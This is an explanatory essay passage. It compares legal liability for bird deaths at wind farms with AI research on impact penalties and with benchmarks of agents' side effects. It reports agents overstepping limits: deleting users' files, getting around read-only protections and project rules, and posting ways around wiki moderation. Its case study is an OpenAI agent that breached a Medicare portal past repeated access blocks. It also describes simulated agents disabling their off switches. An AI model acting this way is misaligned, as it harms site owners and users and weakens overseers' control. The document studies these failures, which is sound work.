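On July 29, 2025, the Interior Department announced a "careful review" of bird deaths at wind farms on migration routes (U.S. Department of the Interior, *Department of the Interior Curbs Preferential Treatment for Wind Energy*, 2025). The department would decide whether the deaths were "incidental" takings under the Migratory Bird Treaty Act and related laws, and would consider permits, violations and penalties. Less than four months earlier, the department's opinion M-37085 had restored the position that the Act does not cover incidental take.

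The Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program noted the apparent tension between the two. It is hard to see how the department could resolve it in the way the announcement implied, because Jorjani's reading of "kill" does not distinguish a turbine from an oil pit. Neither is meant to kill birds. Jorjani had even used wind farms as his best example of businesses that the broad reading treated unfairly.

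Most of the enforcement that followed came under the eagle statute, which the opinion does not affect. On August 4 the department told the Service to refer violations to its lawyers for possible civil or criminal penalties. The Service then demanded records, including counts of dead eagles, from companies with permits.

Ørsted, a Danish energy company, reported two bald eagles that died near its turbines in Nebraska and Illinois. In the violation notice, which Fox News obtained, the Service acknowledged that Ørsted had no earlier wildlife violations and had shown good faith by reporting the deaths. The Service still fined it $16,170 per eagle and made the fines final in January 2026. Fox News later reported that the Service had also proposed a $14,536 penalty for the University of Minnesota, whose research turbine struck a bald eagle while the university was testing collision sensors. These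 were civil penalties, whereas a criminal conviction under the eagle statute would have required proof of knowledge or wanton disregard.

Ørsted had no permit for either wind farm. It could have applied for general permits in the second half of 2024, after the first eagle died in Nebraska. By the time the second eagle died in April 2025, the Service had stopped issuing them to wind farms. The National Law Review's *What to Watch for in 2026* (2026), an analysis by lawyers at Hunton Andrews Kurth, reports that the Service issued none to a wind farm for about a year. In January 2026, a few weeks after renewable energy groups sued, it issued 34 in two weeks.

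In June, a federal judge in Massachusetts dismissed the groups' claim about eagle permits because the freeze had ended, according to the Climate Litigation Database's entry for *Renew Northeast v. U.S. Department of the Interior*. The judge had already blocked five other policies that restricted wind and solar projects, and the government has appealed. Prosecutors do not seem to have charged a wind company under the Migratory Bird Treaty Act since the review began.

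### Is enforcement selective?

Critics have accused the government of favouring wind companies at some times and oil companies at others. When Duke pleaded guilty, The Columbian's *Wind energy company pleads guilty to eagle deaths* (2013) pointed out that the Obama administration had championed wind power while using the Act against oil and power companies. Since 2025, critics have instead complained that the government pursues wind companies and excuses oil companies. White House officials denied any conflict and said the president enforces the law consistently for all forms of energy, according to the Society of Environmental Journalists' *Trump Cracks Down on Bird Deaths, but Only From Wind Turbines*.

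William Woody, the Service's head of law enforcement in 2013, defended the Duke prosecution by saying that the Service cooperates with companies that "make all reasonable efforts" to avoid killing birds, and pursues companies in any industry that don't comply with the law. But in 2025 he told High Country News, for its article *The Trump team sets double standard on migratory bird rules*, that Trump had "singled out wind energy", after an earlier policy of not pursuing incidental take at all.

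Woody's defence fits the older cases fairly well. Duke, PacifiCorp and ESI had received warnings or guidance before they built, and ESI rejected specific advice three times. The precautions were not always cheap, since stopping a turbine means selling less electricity. But other wind companies had changed their operations and paid for permits, and the Justice Department argued that ESI gained an unfair advantage over them. Prosecutors with limited resources can reasonably focus on a company that refuses to do what its competitors do.

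This doesn't explain why the owners of large glass buildings escape prosecution. They could also take known precautions, such as installing screens and exterior shades or dimming their lights. Prosecuting millions of homeowners would be absurd, but an exhibition hall that kills hundreds of birds in a night is much more like a wind farm than a house.

The defence is even weaker for the recent cases. In a joint declaration, the groups that sued in Massachusetts said the Service was now seeking penalties from companies that followed its recommended practices, often over eagles that the companies had reported themselves. They also said that some companies had tried to get permits and that the Service had told them it was not processing applications. These are claims by one side in a lawsuit, though the record of permits supports the claim that processing had stopped. If the rest is accurate,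 a company can no longer avoid punishment by taking precautions.

### Did liability change what companies do?

The best evidence that it did comes from the convicted companies. Their plea agreements required them to spend money on protecting birds, and Duke and PacifiCorp had started to do so during the investigations, but this spending doesn't show that fewer birds died. A photograph published by KNPR (2025) shows that more than ten years after its plea, PacifiCorp had a turbine with one blade painted black near Glenrock, the area of one of the two wind farms in its case. Painting a blade is one way to make it easier for birds to see, but the company's probation had ended years before, and one turbine is little evidence about the rest.

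Evidence that the convictions deterred other companies is weaker. ESI built Cedar Springs in the same county as the wind farms for which Duke and PacifiCorp had been convicted. The Jorjani opinion may have reassured ESI in 2019, but eagles had been dying at the company's wind farms since 2012, and it had not sought permits while the government was applying the broad reading. Grove thinks southeastern Wyoming has probably become a "population sink", a place where golden eagles die faster than they can reproduce. Companies have built many more turbines there since the prosecutions, so this does not prove that the prosecutions failed.

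The 34 permits issued in January 2026 suggest that companies value protection from penalties. But some of that demand had built up during the freeze, and it is stronger evidence about the eagle statute than about the bird Act. A good test would compare eagle deaths per turbine before and after the pleas, at both prosecuted and unprosecuted wind farms, with equally thorough searches for carcasses. Nobody seems to have published such a comparison.

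Liability may also have made companies less willing to look for dead birds or report them. Duke and PacifiCorp found the carcasses that led to their own convictions, and Ørsted paid a fine after notifying the Service voluntarily. If a company has no permit, the carcasses it finds can be used as evidence against it. A permit can remove this problem by requiring the company to monitor deaths and protecting it from penalties for deaths within the agreed limit.

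## How AI researchers have tried to make agents avoid side effects

ESI's plea agreement makes it pay for each further eagle that its turbines kill or injure. Similarly, AI researchers have tried lowering an agent's score during training when it changes things that its task doesn't require it to change. This impact penalty is meant to prevent side effects, which are results that are neither the agent's goal nor its chosen means to that goal. The method had some success in simulated worlds, but it depends on how "change" is defined, and nobody has found a fully satisfactory definition. Many of today's agents run on language models, and developers can tell them in ordinary words to be careful.

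### The broken vase

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) describes a robot that has to move a box across a room, with a vase of water in its path. Its developers train it by reinforcement learning, in which an agent tries many actions and learns to repeat those that earn a high numerical reward. If they reward it only for moving the box, it will probably knock over the vase, because going around takes longer. The reward gives the vase no value, so the robot has a reason to break it even if that saves very little time.

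Developers could subtract points when a robot breaks a vase, but it might also short out an electrical socket or damage the walls, and they can't list every possible side effect. Amodei and colleagues therefore wanted a general penalty for changing the environment. They expected side effects to be bad on average, because people have already arranged their surroundings roughly as they like them. They also acknowledged that change is only a proxy for harm to others, which is what matters. An agent has no reason to avoid a side effect that everyone likes. In Shavell's model, strict liability makes a company pay for this same harm to others.

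### States the agent can no longer reach

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, divided the design of an impact penalty into two choices. Developers need a baseline to compare the world with, and a measure of how far the world has moved from it. At each step the agent receives

*r* − *β* · *d*(*s*; *s*′),

where *r* is the reward for the task, *s* is the state of the world after the agent's action and *s*′ is the baseline state. The measure *d* gives the difference between them, and *β* sets how heavily it counts. One possible baseline is the state the world would be in if the agent had done nothing.

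Relative reachability bases *d* on what the agent can still bring about. In its simplest version, *R*(*s*; *x*) is 1 if the agent can get from state *s* to state *x*, and 0 if it can't. Then

*d*(*s*; *s*′) = (1/*N*) Σ max(*R*(*s*′; *x*) − *R*(*s*; *x*), 0),

where the sum covers all *N* possible states *x*. The result is the share of possible states that the agent has put out of reach.

Suppose a robot earns 1 point for crossing a room with a vase in its path and loses 0.05 for each move. Walking straight through the vase takes one move and walking around it takes three, so without a penalty the robot scores 0.95 by breaking the vase and 0.85 by sparing it. A state of this room consists of the robot's position and the condition of the vase. Breaking the vase makes half of all states permanently unreachable, because the vase is whole in half of them, so the penalty, weighted by *β*, is 0.5*β*.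 Walking around the vase incurs no penalty, because the robot can always walk back. The robot will therefore spare the vase if 0.95 − 0.5*β* is less than 0.85, which is true when *β* is above 0.2.

A penalty that is too heavy would prevent useful work. Krakovna and colleagues gave the example of an omelette, which nobody can make without breaking eggs. If the omelette is worth 1 point and breaking the eggs puts half the states out of reach, a robot with *β* above 2 will not make it. Developers have to choose a *β* high enough to save the vase and low enough to allow the omelette.

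An older measure depended only on whether the agent could return to the baseline state, so any irreversible action received the maximum penalty, whether it broke one vase or a hundred. The counting rule in the Corbin Farm case has the same defect. The older measure also failed a test from *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), a set of small simulated worlds for safety research. In the test, the agent has to push a box out of its way, and the shortest route wedges the box permanently in a corner. Agents with the older measure took that route, while agents with relative reachability took a slightly longer one and left the box where they could still move it.

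The relative reachability penalty grows with the amount of damage, but not in proportion to it. In a room with many vases, each broken vase makes half of the remaining reachable states unreachable, so the total penalty for *k* broken vases is *β*(1 − (1/2)*ᵏ*). The first vase adds 0.5*β* to the penalty and the eleventh adds less than 0.0005*β*, so a robot that has already broken ten has almost no reason to spare the others.

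### The ability to pursue other goals

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, proposed a more general measure, attainable utility preservation. As well as its task, the agent learns how well it could pursue several other goals, which the developers can generate at random. *Qᵢ*(*s*, *a*) is the score the agent could expect on goal *i* if it took action *a* in state *s* and then pursued that goal as well as possible. The symbol ∅ stands for doing nothing for one step. The formulas are

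penalty(*s*, *a*) = Σ |*Qᵢ*(*s*, *a*) − *Qᵢ*(*s*, ∅)|

adjusted reward = *R*(*s*, *a*) − *λ* · penalty(*s*, *a*) / scale(*s*),

where scale(*s*) is the sum of the scores *Qᵢ*(*s*, ∅) and *λ* sets the weight of the penalty.

Suppose there are two other goals in the room with one vase: keeping the vase whole and standing at the far wall. The table gives made-up scores for the robot's first move.

| First move | Vase whole | At the far wall | Penalty ÷ scale |
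|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 10 | 8 | 0 |
| Walk through the vase | 0 | 9 | 11/18 = 0.61 |
| Start walking around it | 10 | 8.5 | 0.5/18 = 0.03 |

With *λ* at 0.67, the default in the 2019 experiments, walking through the vase lowers the robot's score by 0.41, from 0.95 to 0.54. Walking around it lowers the score by about 0.02 a move, to roughly 0.79, so the robot goes around.

The rationale for using random goals is that broken equipment makes many different goals harder to achieve, probably including the one the developers failed to specify. In simulated worlds a few squares across, five random goals were enough.

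The penalty applies to gains in ability as well as losses. If it applied only to losses, an agent about to be shut down could disable its off switch without being penalized, because staying on increases what it can do. Krakovna and colleagues observed this in one of their tests. When the baseline was doing nothing, agents penalized only for losses disabled the switch, while agents penalized for any change left it alone.

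### SafeLife

These worlds had only dozens of states and one possible side effect each. *SafeLife 1.0* (2019) introduced a much harder test. It is based on Conway's Game of Life, a grid whose cells come to life or die depending on how many live neighbours they have. An agent walks around the grid building or removing patterns, and can wreck other patterns just by coming close to them.

Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, rewarded agents for creating grey cells in marked places or for removing red ones. The reward did not depend on green cells, which represented everything else people might care about. The researchers measured side effects with a score the agent never saw, comparing where the green cells ended up with where they would have been if nobody had interfered.

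The researchers used only one random goal because learning many would have taken too long in a world with billions of states. The agent first explored at random for 100,000 steps, and a neural network learned to compress what it saw into a single number. The random goal was to raise that number. The agent spent a million steps learning how well it could pursue this goal, then trained on the real task with the penalty for 3.9 million steps in most experiments. For each task, the researchers generally made four sets of eight levels and averaged five runs on each set.

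| Task | Side effects, compared with the same training method without a penalty | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Build patterns, few green cells | 28% | Higher |
| Build patterns, many green cells | 63% | Lower |
| Build patterns while new cells appear at random | 39% | 111% |
| Remove red cells | About 75% | About the same |

These are good results for a penalty that contained no information about green cells, and the gain in reward on two tasks was unexpected. But the agents were tested on the same levels they had trained on. In the two static tasks with the weakest results, a crude penalty for any change from the starting state reduced side effects more, though the agent earned less reward. When new cells appeared at random, the agent with the crude penalty usually earned no reward. Attainable utility preservation also needed a carefully chosen weight. When the researchers raised *λ* well above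 its usual value, the agent stopped moving.

### The trouble with "doing nothing"

Every impact penalty needs a baseline, and each of the obvious choices has a flaw. The simplest baseline is the state of the world when the agent started. Krakovna and colleagues tested it in a simulated sushi restaurant, where a conveyor belt carries a dish towards a hungry customer. The agent's only task was to cross the room, but it also took the dish off the belt, because sushi can't be restored to its starting state once it is eaten. A penalty with this baseline gives the agent a reason to prevent all irreversible changes, including those that other people want.

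Comparing the world with what would have happened if the agent had never acted solves that problem, but it can lead the agent to undo its own work. In a second test, the agent earned a reward for rescuing a vase from a belt that would have carried it off the end. The vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing, so an intact vase counted as a deviation. After collecting its reward, the agent put the vase back on the belt to break.

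Turner and colleagues therefore compared each action with doing nothing at that step only, as in the formula above. The agent is penalized once for moving the vase and gains nothing by undoing the rescue. However, this version can miss delayed effects. Suppose the agent will be shut down unless it disables its off switch within two steps. With the researchers' usual settings, its score for the goal of staying on is 250 if it disables the switch at once and 249 if it waits a step, since it can still disable the switch on the next one. The agent is penalized for a difference of only 1, although shutdown would have reduced the score to 0. The simple version of the agent failed this test. Simulating both futures several steps ahead fixes this, but it requires a good model of the world.

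Doing nothing can also be dangerous. Krakovna and colleagues imagined an agent driving a car on a winding road, where doing nothing at any moment leads to a crash. If the agent's effects are measured against doing nothing, it gets no penalty for spilling coffee in the car, because the crash would have spilled it anyway. A better baseline would be to keep following the road, but somebody would have to work out the equivalent for every task.

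The step-by-step comparison also never penalizes an agent for doing nothing. Once there is oil in a tank, an agent in charge of it can leave the tank uncovered without penalty, however many ducks land in the oil. The penalty includes nothing like the duty to act that the Second Circuit relied on in the FMC case.

### A thousand small harms

Amodei and colleagues suggested that an agent could have a limited "budget" of impact. The effect of a budget depends on whether it covers each action or the whole job. Suppose an action has a one in a thousand chance of breaking a vase, and a broken vase carries a penalty of 10. The expected penalty is 0.01. If the agent may ignore any penalty below 0.05, it can take the action a thousand times, with a 63 percent chance of breaking at least one vase. The same arithmetic applies to bird deaths across a network of power poles. A budget for the whole job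 would stop the agent sooner. But if a thousand agents each have their own budget, the harm can still add up, as bird deaths do across a million picture windows.

Attainable utility preservation has no such threshold. It penalizes the agent for every action, so a thousand equal effects bring a thousand times the penalty of one. This is close to strict liability with full compensation, and it would be the right approach if the penalties matched the harm. In practice, the agent relies on learned estimates, whose errors can easily be larger than a very small effect. The thousandth harm may also be worse than the first. Losing one golden eagle matters more to a shrinking population than to a large one, but a fixed penalty per eagle would not reflect this.

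The penalties may also fail to match what people care about. Relative reachability gives every state equal weight, so it penalizes killing a duck no more than snapping a twig. Krakovna and colleagues proposed giving some states more weight and learning the weights from human feedback. That would help, but it brings back some of the work that a general penalty was meant to avoid.

*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) proposes a method for setting *λ* that adjusts the weight while the agent is running, to guarantee that the long-run rate of bad outcomes stays within a limit. Limiting the rate is better than judging each action alone because it covers many actions at once, but it does not limit the total. An agent allowed one bad outcome per thousand actions could cause a thousand bad outcomes over a million actions.

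### Written instructions

A language model has learned from an enormous amount of human writing, so it can distinguish a broken vase from a broken egg without a formula. Developers can simply tell it to avoid side effects. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company's models should behave, tells the model to take extra care with actions whose effects are "difficult or impossible to reverse", such as sending an email or deleting a file. Its example is a user who asks an assistant to "clean up my desktop" and loses all the files. To avoid such mistakes, the model should consider which actions depend on its assumptions about what the user wants, and ask questions where appropriate.

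In *Our approach to the Model Spec*, OpenAI says it expects agents to fill in missing details themselves "while carefully controlling real-world side effects". These aims conflict, because an agent that asks about every detail is of little use. Developers of an impact penalty settle the trade-off in advance by choosing the penalty's weight, *λ*, whereas an instruction to take "extra care" leaves it to the model's judgement in each case.

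The *Model Spec*'s emphasis on irreversible effects resembles relative reachability. It also has something like a baseline, since the model is supposed to "default to inaction" when two of the spec's most basic rules conflict. That is sensible for an assistant writing an email, but it has the same weakness as before if the agent is halfway through a job that is dangerous to abandon.

OpenAI acknowledges that its released models do not yet fully follow the document. Guo and Wolfe (2026), in *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, tested several of them on 596 short prompts, and compliance ranged from 72 percent for the older GPT-4o to 89 percent for GPT-5 Thinking. The prompts involve only text conversations, and OpenAI measures agents' behaviour internally, so these scores are little evidence of whether the instructions on side effects work.

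### What agents change without being asked

Outside researchers have begun to measure agents' side effects. In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave ordinary programming jobs to four products that can run commands on a user's computer. In one job, the user asks the product to tidy a folder that contains two junk files and an old-looking file with the only copy of some important passwords. Three of the four products deleted the passwords.

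Anthropic's Claude Code never overstepped when the request stated exactly what the agent was allowed to touch. When the researchers removed only that statement, Claude Code overstepped in 17.1 percent of cases. The design of the product also mattered. The same model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, overstepped in 1.1 to 27.7 percent of runs, depending on which product it was in. OpenHands, which stops to ask the user, had the lowest rates.

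Lim and Neo (2026), in *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, also found that a clear rule helps but doesn't stop every model. They took 100 real programming sessions, cut each one partway through and had another AI system play the user from there. In one scenario, the agent needed to edit a read-only file. The three models they tested got around the protection, or tried to, in 87 to 94 of the 100 sessions. An agent might reasonably assume the lock was a fault, so the researchers repeated the test with a written project rule against editing such files. GPT-5.6 Terra and DeepSeek V4 Pro stopped completely. Kimi K3 still did it in 13 sessions, including one in which it called the rule a "hard constraint" and then wrote, "I need to work around it."

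In another scenario the user only asked questions, such as why a program was slow. Kimi K3 changed files anyway in 31 of 100 sessions, DeepSeek V4 Pro in 15 and GPT-5.6 Terra in 6. A person checked ten of the automated verdicts and disagreed with three, because the agent had edited only comments or documentation. Lim and Neo kept the strict standard, under which any edit counts, although allowing small changes would have made the results look better.

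Telling an agent to ask when it is unsure is less reliable than giving it a specific rule. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested 11 models on 201 office tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. In 45 of them, the request was ambiguous. For example, a user wants to forward Alice's email about a plan, but two of her emails have the same subject. Every model had instructions to ask instead of guessing, but the models acted without asking 38.8 percent of the time.

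Across all tasks, the models made unauthorised changes in 15.2 percent of runs, and in 12.8 percent of the runs that counted as successful. The second figure overstates how often an agent completes a task properly and also does something extra, because the ambiguous tasks had no goal that the agent could fail to meet. Excluding those tasks, the figure is 4.1 percent. Not every unauthorised change is harmful. An agent that answers a customer's email and also adds a comment to the related ticket has exceeded its instructions, but the user might be pleased.

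Requiring the agent to get confirmation cut unauthorised changes by 52 to 71 percent in three models, but it also lowered their task completion rates by 13 to 17 percentage points. Written instructions have therefore not removed the trade-off between caution and usefulness, which also appears when *λ* is raised far enough.

*VeriHarm-Bench* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested four strong coding models on 150 tasks. The models completed 95 percent of the tasks, but only 37 percent without causing a particular harm the researchers were checking for. In one task, the user wanted a program that would add the contents of one file to another and could run repeatedly without adding them twice. An agent met the requirement by emptying the first file.

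These rates don't show how often agents cause harm in everyday use, because the researchers reworded ordinary requests until a weaker model did the job and caused harm, then chose the best 150 examples. People reviewed a sample of 25 and considered four invalid. The result does show that stronger models often repeat the mistakes of weaker ones. In *SNARE* (2026), about one in five harmless requests led coding agents to overstep, but its method also searches for scenarios that will make them do so. In Lim and Neo's more realistic sessions, roughly seven in ten received the lowest possible score for overstepping, although the simulated user was steering the agent towards trouble.

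All of these tests evaluate one run at a time, and they miss some kinds of effect entirely. *Task Success Is Not Enough* ignores any action that only reads information, and Chen and colleagues check only the final state of the agent's own test computer. An agent that requested the same web page ten thousand times would pass both tests, even if its requests, combined with those of other agents, made the website unusable.

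## Two recent harms from AI systems: overloaded websites and a breached Medicare portal

A website's owner pays to answer every automated request, and Wikipedia's owner has complained about the cost since 2025. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent caused a much more concentrated harm when it broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. The bird cases suggest four questions about each harm: whether it was a by-product or a chosen means, whether anyone could have foreseen it, whether anyone had been warned, and whether a cheap precaution was available.

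### Wikimedia's crawler traffic

The non-profit Wikimedia Foundation runs Wikipedia and Wikimedia Commons, a library of 144 million images, videos and other files. In *How crawlers impact the operations of the Wikimedia projects* (2025), Mueller, Danis and Lavagetto, who work for the foundation, reported that demand had grown significantly since the beginning of 2024. The bandwidth used to download multimedia rose by 50 percent, according to IET's *AI scraper bots putting costly strain on Wikimedia infrastructure*. The foundation blamed crawlers, programs that automatically visit web pages and copy them. Companies use the copies to train language models, among other things.

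Techdirt's *AI Crawlers Are Harming Wikimedia, Bringing Open Source Sites To Their Knees* (2025) reports that bots accounted for about 35 percent of Wikimedia's page views but at least 65 percent of its most expensive traffic. Per page view, bots generated about three and a half times as much of that traffic as people did. A large website keeps copies of its popular pages in data centres near its readers, so it can cope with a rush to one article, such as Jimmy Carter's when he died in December 2024. Crawlers also request obscure pages, which the site more often has to fetch from its core data centre at greater cost.

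These figures include bots unrelated to AI, so they overstate AI companies' share by an unknown amount. Besides the encyclopedia, the crawlers target the Wikimedia Foundation's bug tracker and code review site, according to its slides *Bot traffic at Wikimedia*. Techdirt reports that many open source software projects are also struggling with aggressive crawlers.

### Why one request does no noticeable harm

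The simplest textbook model of a queue shows how the harm builds up. Suppose requests arrive at random and one server answers them in turn. If the server can handle *m* requests a second and *n* arrive, the average time a visitor waits for an answer is

1 / (*m* − *n*) seconds.

The table uses a made-up server that can handle 1,000 requests a second, and adds a crawler that makes 10 a second.

| Existing requests per second | Average wait without the crawler | Average wait with the crawler |
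|---|---|---|
| 500 | 2 milliseconds | 2.04 milliseconds |
| 900 | 10 milliseconds | 11 milliseconds |
| 980 | 50 milliseconds | 100 milliseconds |
| 990 | 100 milliseconds | Grows without limit |

The crawler behaves the same way in each row. On a half-empty server it adds 0.04 milliseconds, which nobody would notice, but on a nearly full one it doubles the wait or brings the site to a halt. The fifty crawlers that raised the load from 500 requests to 1,000 are equally responsible for the halt, although the first had almost no measurable effect. An operator can't work out the harm from its own crawler's requests alone, because the harm depends on how many other crawlers are running.

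Wikimedia's readers mostly don't notice the excess traffic because its engineers block the worst of it first. The foundation's post, which the blogger jsr6720 quotes in *Robots all the way down*, describes "constant disruption" for the team that does the blocking. The harm is more often lost staff time and bigger bills than slow pages, so it is harder for outsiders to notice.

### What the crawlers' operators could have done

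The load on Wikimedia's servers is a by-product of crawling. Overloading the site doesn't help the crawler's operator, because the crawler would collect pages just as well, and probably faster, from a site with unlimited capacity.

The load is also foreseeable, at least for a large operator. A company that requests millions of pages can expect to use a good deal of other people's server capacity, much as a utility with thousands of unprotected poles can expect to electrocute birds. It is much harder to predict that a particular site will fail on a particular day.

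The foundation's complaint, public since April 2025, is a warning to companies that run crawlers, and a company whose crawler suddenly stops receiving pages has been warned fairly directly. But the foundation's traffic figures don't identify the companies, so they don't show which ones kept crawling after a block.

The obvious precaution is to request pages more slowly and keep the copies, which requires little of the collector except time. Wikimedia also offers its content as bulk downloads. In a forum discussion of the post, *Crawlers impact the operations of the Wikimedia projects*, one user called crawling the "dumbest part" of the affair for that reason. Another had tried a download and found it so unintuitive that his database software could not process the files. Two forum comments are thin evidence, but the second suggests that the bulk downloads were harder to use than they looked.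 That comment also concerned text, whereas the 50 percent growth was in multimedia.

Some companies have sued over crawling, though Techdirt considers this impractical for open source projects. *eBay v. Bidder's Edge* (2000) offers one answer to the objection that each crawler does very little harm. A federal trial judge in California ordered a company to stop its automated searches of eBay's auctions, treating them as a trespass on eBay's computers. The searches used only a small part of eBay's capacity, but the judge reasoned that other companies would start doing the same if he allowed them. Under this approach, each operator is answerable for a harm that many crawlers cause together, but a plaintiff still needs enough money to sue each one.

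### The breach of the Medicare portal

The Medicare Statistics Reporting Service is a public website where researchers look up total spending on health care and drug subsidies, according to Broadband Breakfast's *OpenAI's Breach of Australian Health Department Website Prompts Rebuke From Prime Minister* (2026). Services Australia, which administers Medicare, runs the site. The best account of the breach is in almost 100 pages of emails and text messages tabled in the Australian parliament in November. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) sets them out as a timeline.

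OpenAI had asked an internal agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of the company's public models, to research medical spending. The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from another body, the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. On June 18 (early on June 19 in eastern Australia), it found a weakness in the Medicare portal and retrieved both public and non-public data. It also read some of the server's program files and settings, and created a small test file there.

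OpenAI told Services Australia that it had found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records, deleted anything or kept a way back in. The government also said that the agent had accessed no personal information. Much less is known about the other government sites involved. When the Medicare breach became public, *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”* (Hollingworth, 2026) reported that three other government systems might have been compromised. By October, OpenAI had given notice about a sixth government site, according to *OpenAI's Kwon Apologizes to Australia's AI Inquiry* (Bot Mutiny, 2026).

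### Why the government heard only in September

The prime minister's office learned of the breach three months after it happened. Both OpenAI and the government contributed to the delay.

| Period in 2026 | Days | Reason for the delay |
|---|---|---|
| June 19 to August 12 | 54 | OpenAI had not recorded the breach |
| August 12 to September 10 | 29 | OpenAI knew but had not told the government |
| September 10 to 19 | 9 | The news had not reached senior officials |

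During a test in July, OpenAI's agents attacked the systems of several other companies, including Hugging Face, a platform where AI researchers share models and data. OpenAI had not been looking for the Medicare breach in June, but after these attacks it searched what it called "billions" of past training and evaluation runs and found the incident.

The next 29 days are harder to excuse. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, made little effort to excuse them when he appeared before a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney on October 6. He said the company had learned "that it is better to inform, even with partial information", as Pearlman (2026) reports in *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*. At the same hearing, Dave Orr, the head of safeguards at Anthropic, said his company would have given notice of such a breach "within a matter of days or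 sooner". That is easy for a competitor to promise, but it suggests that the industry does not consider a month normal.

OpenAI eventually emailed an address that Services Australia keeps for security tips from the public. Staff found the email about a day and a half later, during a daily check of the inbox, and confirmed the weakness on September 15. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, announced the breach on September 24.

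### A means to the agent's goal

The agent was looking for data on medical spending and got some of it by breaking into the Medicare portal. Unlike the load on Wikimedia's servers, the intrusion was therefore not a side effect by the usual definition, which excludes an agent's chosen means.

Kwon, however, called the breaches accidental and told the inquiry that OpenAI's models had acted "in ways they were not directed to". If so, the company did not want the intrusion, although its agent chose it. The published accounts only summarise the agent's task, so it is unclear whether anyone had told it to use only public data. Dana McKay, a computing academic at RMIT University in Melbourne, was unimpressed by the distinction between what the company wanted and what its agent did. In Information Age's *Experts say OpenAI should be charged for Medicare attack* (2026), she called the word "misaligned"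 a bit disingenuous, because "the models are programmed to overcome obstacles".

### What OpenAI could have foreseen

McKay's remark is also an argument about foreseeability. A developer that trains an agent to get around obstacles, removes some safeguards and connects it to the internet can expect it to eventually get around an obstacle it shouldn't. The argument is plausible but very general. The Tenth Circuit upheld Apollo's conviction because the company knew that its own equipment trapped birds, and there is much less public evidence of what OpenAI knew by mid-June.

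The Hugging Face attack came too late to count as a warning, but an episode on a German wiki may have come early enough. OpenAI agents had been posting there, and when the wiki's moderators started deleting the pages in June, one agent posted a way around the deletions for the others (Fortune, 2026). The agents stopped abruptly after the wiki received visits from web addresses linked to OpenAI. The researchers who discovered this inferred that OpenAI's employees had probably found out and shut the agents down. If they did so before June 18, OpenAI had some notice that its agents were getting around other people's controls, but the order of events is uncertain.

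According to the AI Incident Database's entry for the Government of Australia, the agent reportedly continued past repeated access blocks. A person who did that would have trouble claiming he didn't know he was unwelcome. But a block serves as a warning to a company only if someone there sees it, and OpenAI seems not to have noticed for almost two months. The evidence was in its own records throughout, just as the dead birds were in Dale Walker's exhaust pipes. The Tenth Circuit did not hold Walker's failure to look against him, and under the same approach OpenAI would benefit from not having checked.

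The Australian government had also been warned. In 2024 the national auditor found that Services Australia was not well placed to keep operating or recover after a major cyber attack (GovTech Review, *Some agencies unprepared for a significant cyber incident*, 2024). The Protective Security Policy Framework's *Cyber Security Readiness in the Frontier AI Era*, an official advisory online before the breach, told agencies that advanced AI made known weaknesses and old systems more dangerous. According to iTnews' *Gov urges agencies to fix security basics before buying into frontier AI*, the advisory predicted a "vulnerability storm" and mainly advised agencies to fix long-neglected basics. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026), the country's cyber intelligence agency, published a more specific notice about AI agents on July 24, five weeks after the breach.

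None of this excuses OpenAI, because leaving a door unlocked is not the same as inviting someone in. But it does mean that both OpenAI and the portal's operator could have prevented the breach, whereas the birds could not have prevented their deaths.

### Was there a cheap precaution?

Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the AI institute at the University of New South Wales, told Information Age that an AI company can prevent such break-ins simply by taking the agent's computer off the internet. That would certainly have worked, and it costs almost nothing, but an agent whose job is to research public spending may be of little use offline. OpenAI could instead have limited the agent to certain sites, or paused it for human review after it had been blocked several times. Either measure would have made the agent somewhat less useful.

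Bot Mutiny has reported that, according to OpenAI, reviewing its agents' activity for breaches afterwards costs more than $500,000 a day. A control that automatically stops an agent when a website refuses access would probably cost far less, but OpenAI has to install it before the run. Kwon promised more monitoring while new models are in training, immediate notice to anyone affected, and a review of tests going back to November 2025.

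### Who might be liable

The government said at first that it would pursue criminal charges if it could, but it had not yet determined who was legally responsible, according to The Queenslander's *OpenAI apologises for Medicare hack, creates task force* (2026). Blaine Hattie, a lawyer, told Information Age that one relevant federal crime was "unauthorised access to, or modification of, restricted data", though he could not say whether anyone had committed it.

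The difficulty is proving a guilty mind. Hattie pointed out that an AI agent is not a legal person and so "cannot hold intent or knowledge at all". Prosecutors would have to prove the intent or knowledge of the company or of somebody in it, which he thought would be very difficult if the agent did something its operator neither directed nor foresaw. A strict liability offence like the bird Act's misdemeanour would not require that proof. Prosecutors would still have to show that the agent's act counted as OpenAI's, much as they had to show that leaving a tank uncovered counted as "taking" a duck.

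Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that on November 10 the government announced plans for an AI safety regulator that could impose "significant penalties" on companies, including those that do not report incidents quickly. The government also accepted all 18 recommendations from a review by federal agencies. One was to consider a new crime of "failure to prevent". A company would be guilty if an AI model it had developed engaged in harmful conduct and the company had not taken reasonable steps to prevent the harm. The government has agreed only to consider the crime, and a new law would presumably not apply to what happened in June. Albanese called the breach's direct implications "minor" but the incident "completely unacceptable". He did not directly answer when a reporter asked whether OpenAI had escaped charges because it had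 not technically broken the law.

The proposed crime would spell out a duty to prevent harm, which the Second Circuit did not do in the FMC decision. A company that had taken reasonable steps would be innocent even if its agent broke into something, so this would not be a strict liability crime. Courts would have to decide whether reasonable steps include keeping an agent offline or stopping it at the first refusal.

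The proposal would be much harder to apply to the crawlers that slowed Wikimedia's site. A prosecutor would first have to show that a particular company's model had engaged in harmful conduct, and each company could reply that its own requests had slowed the site by only a fraction of a millisecond.

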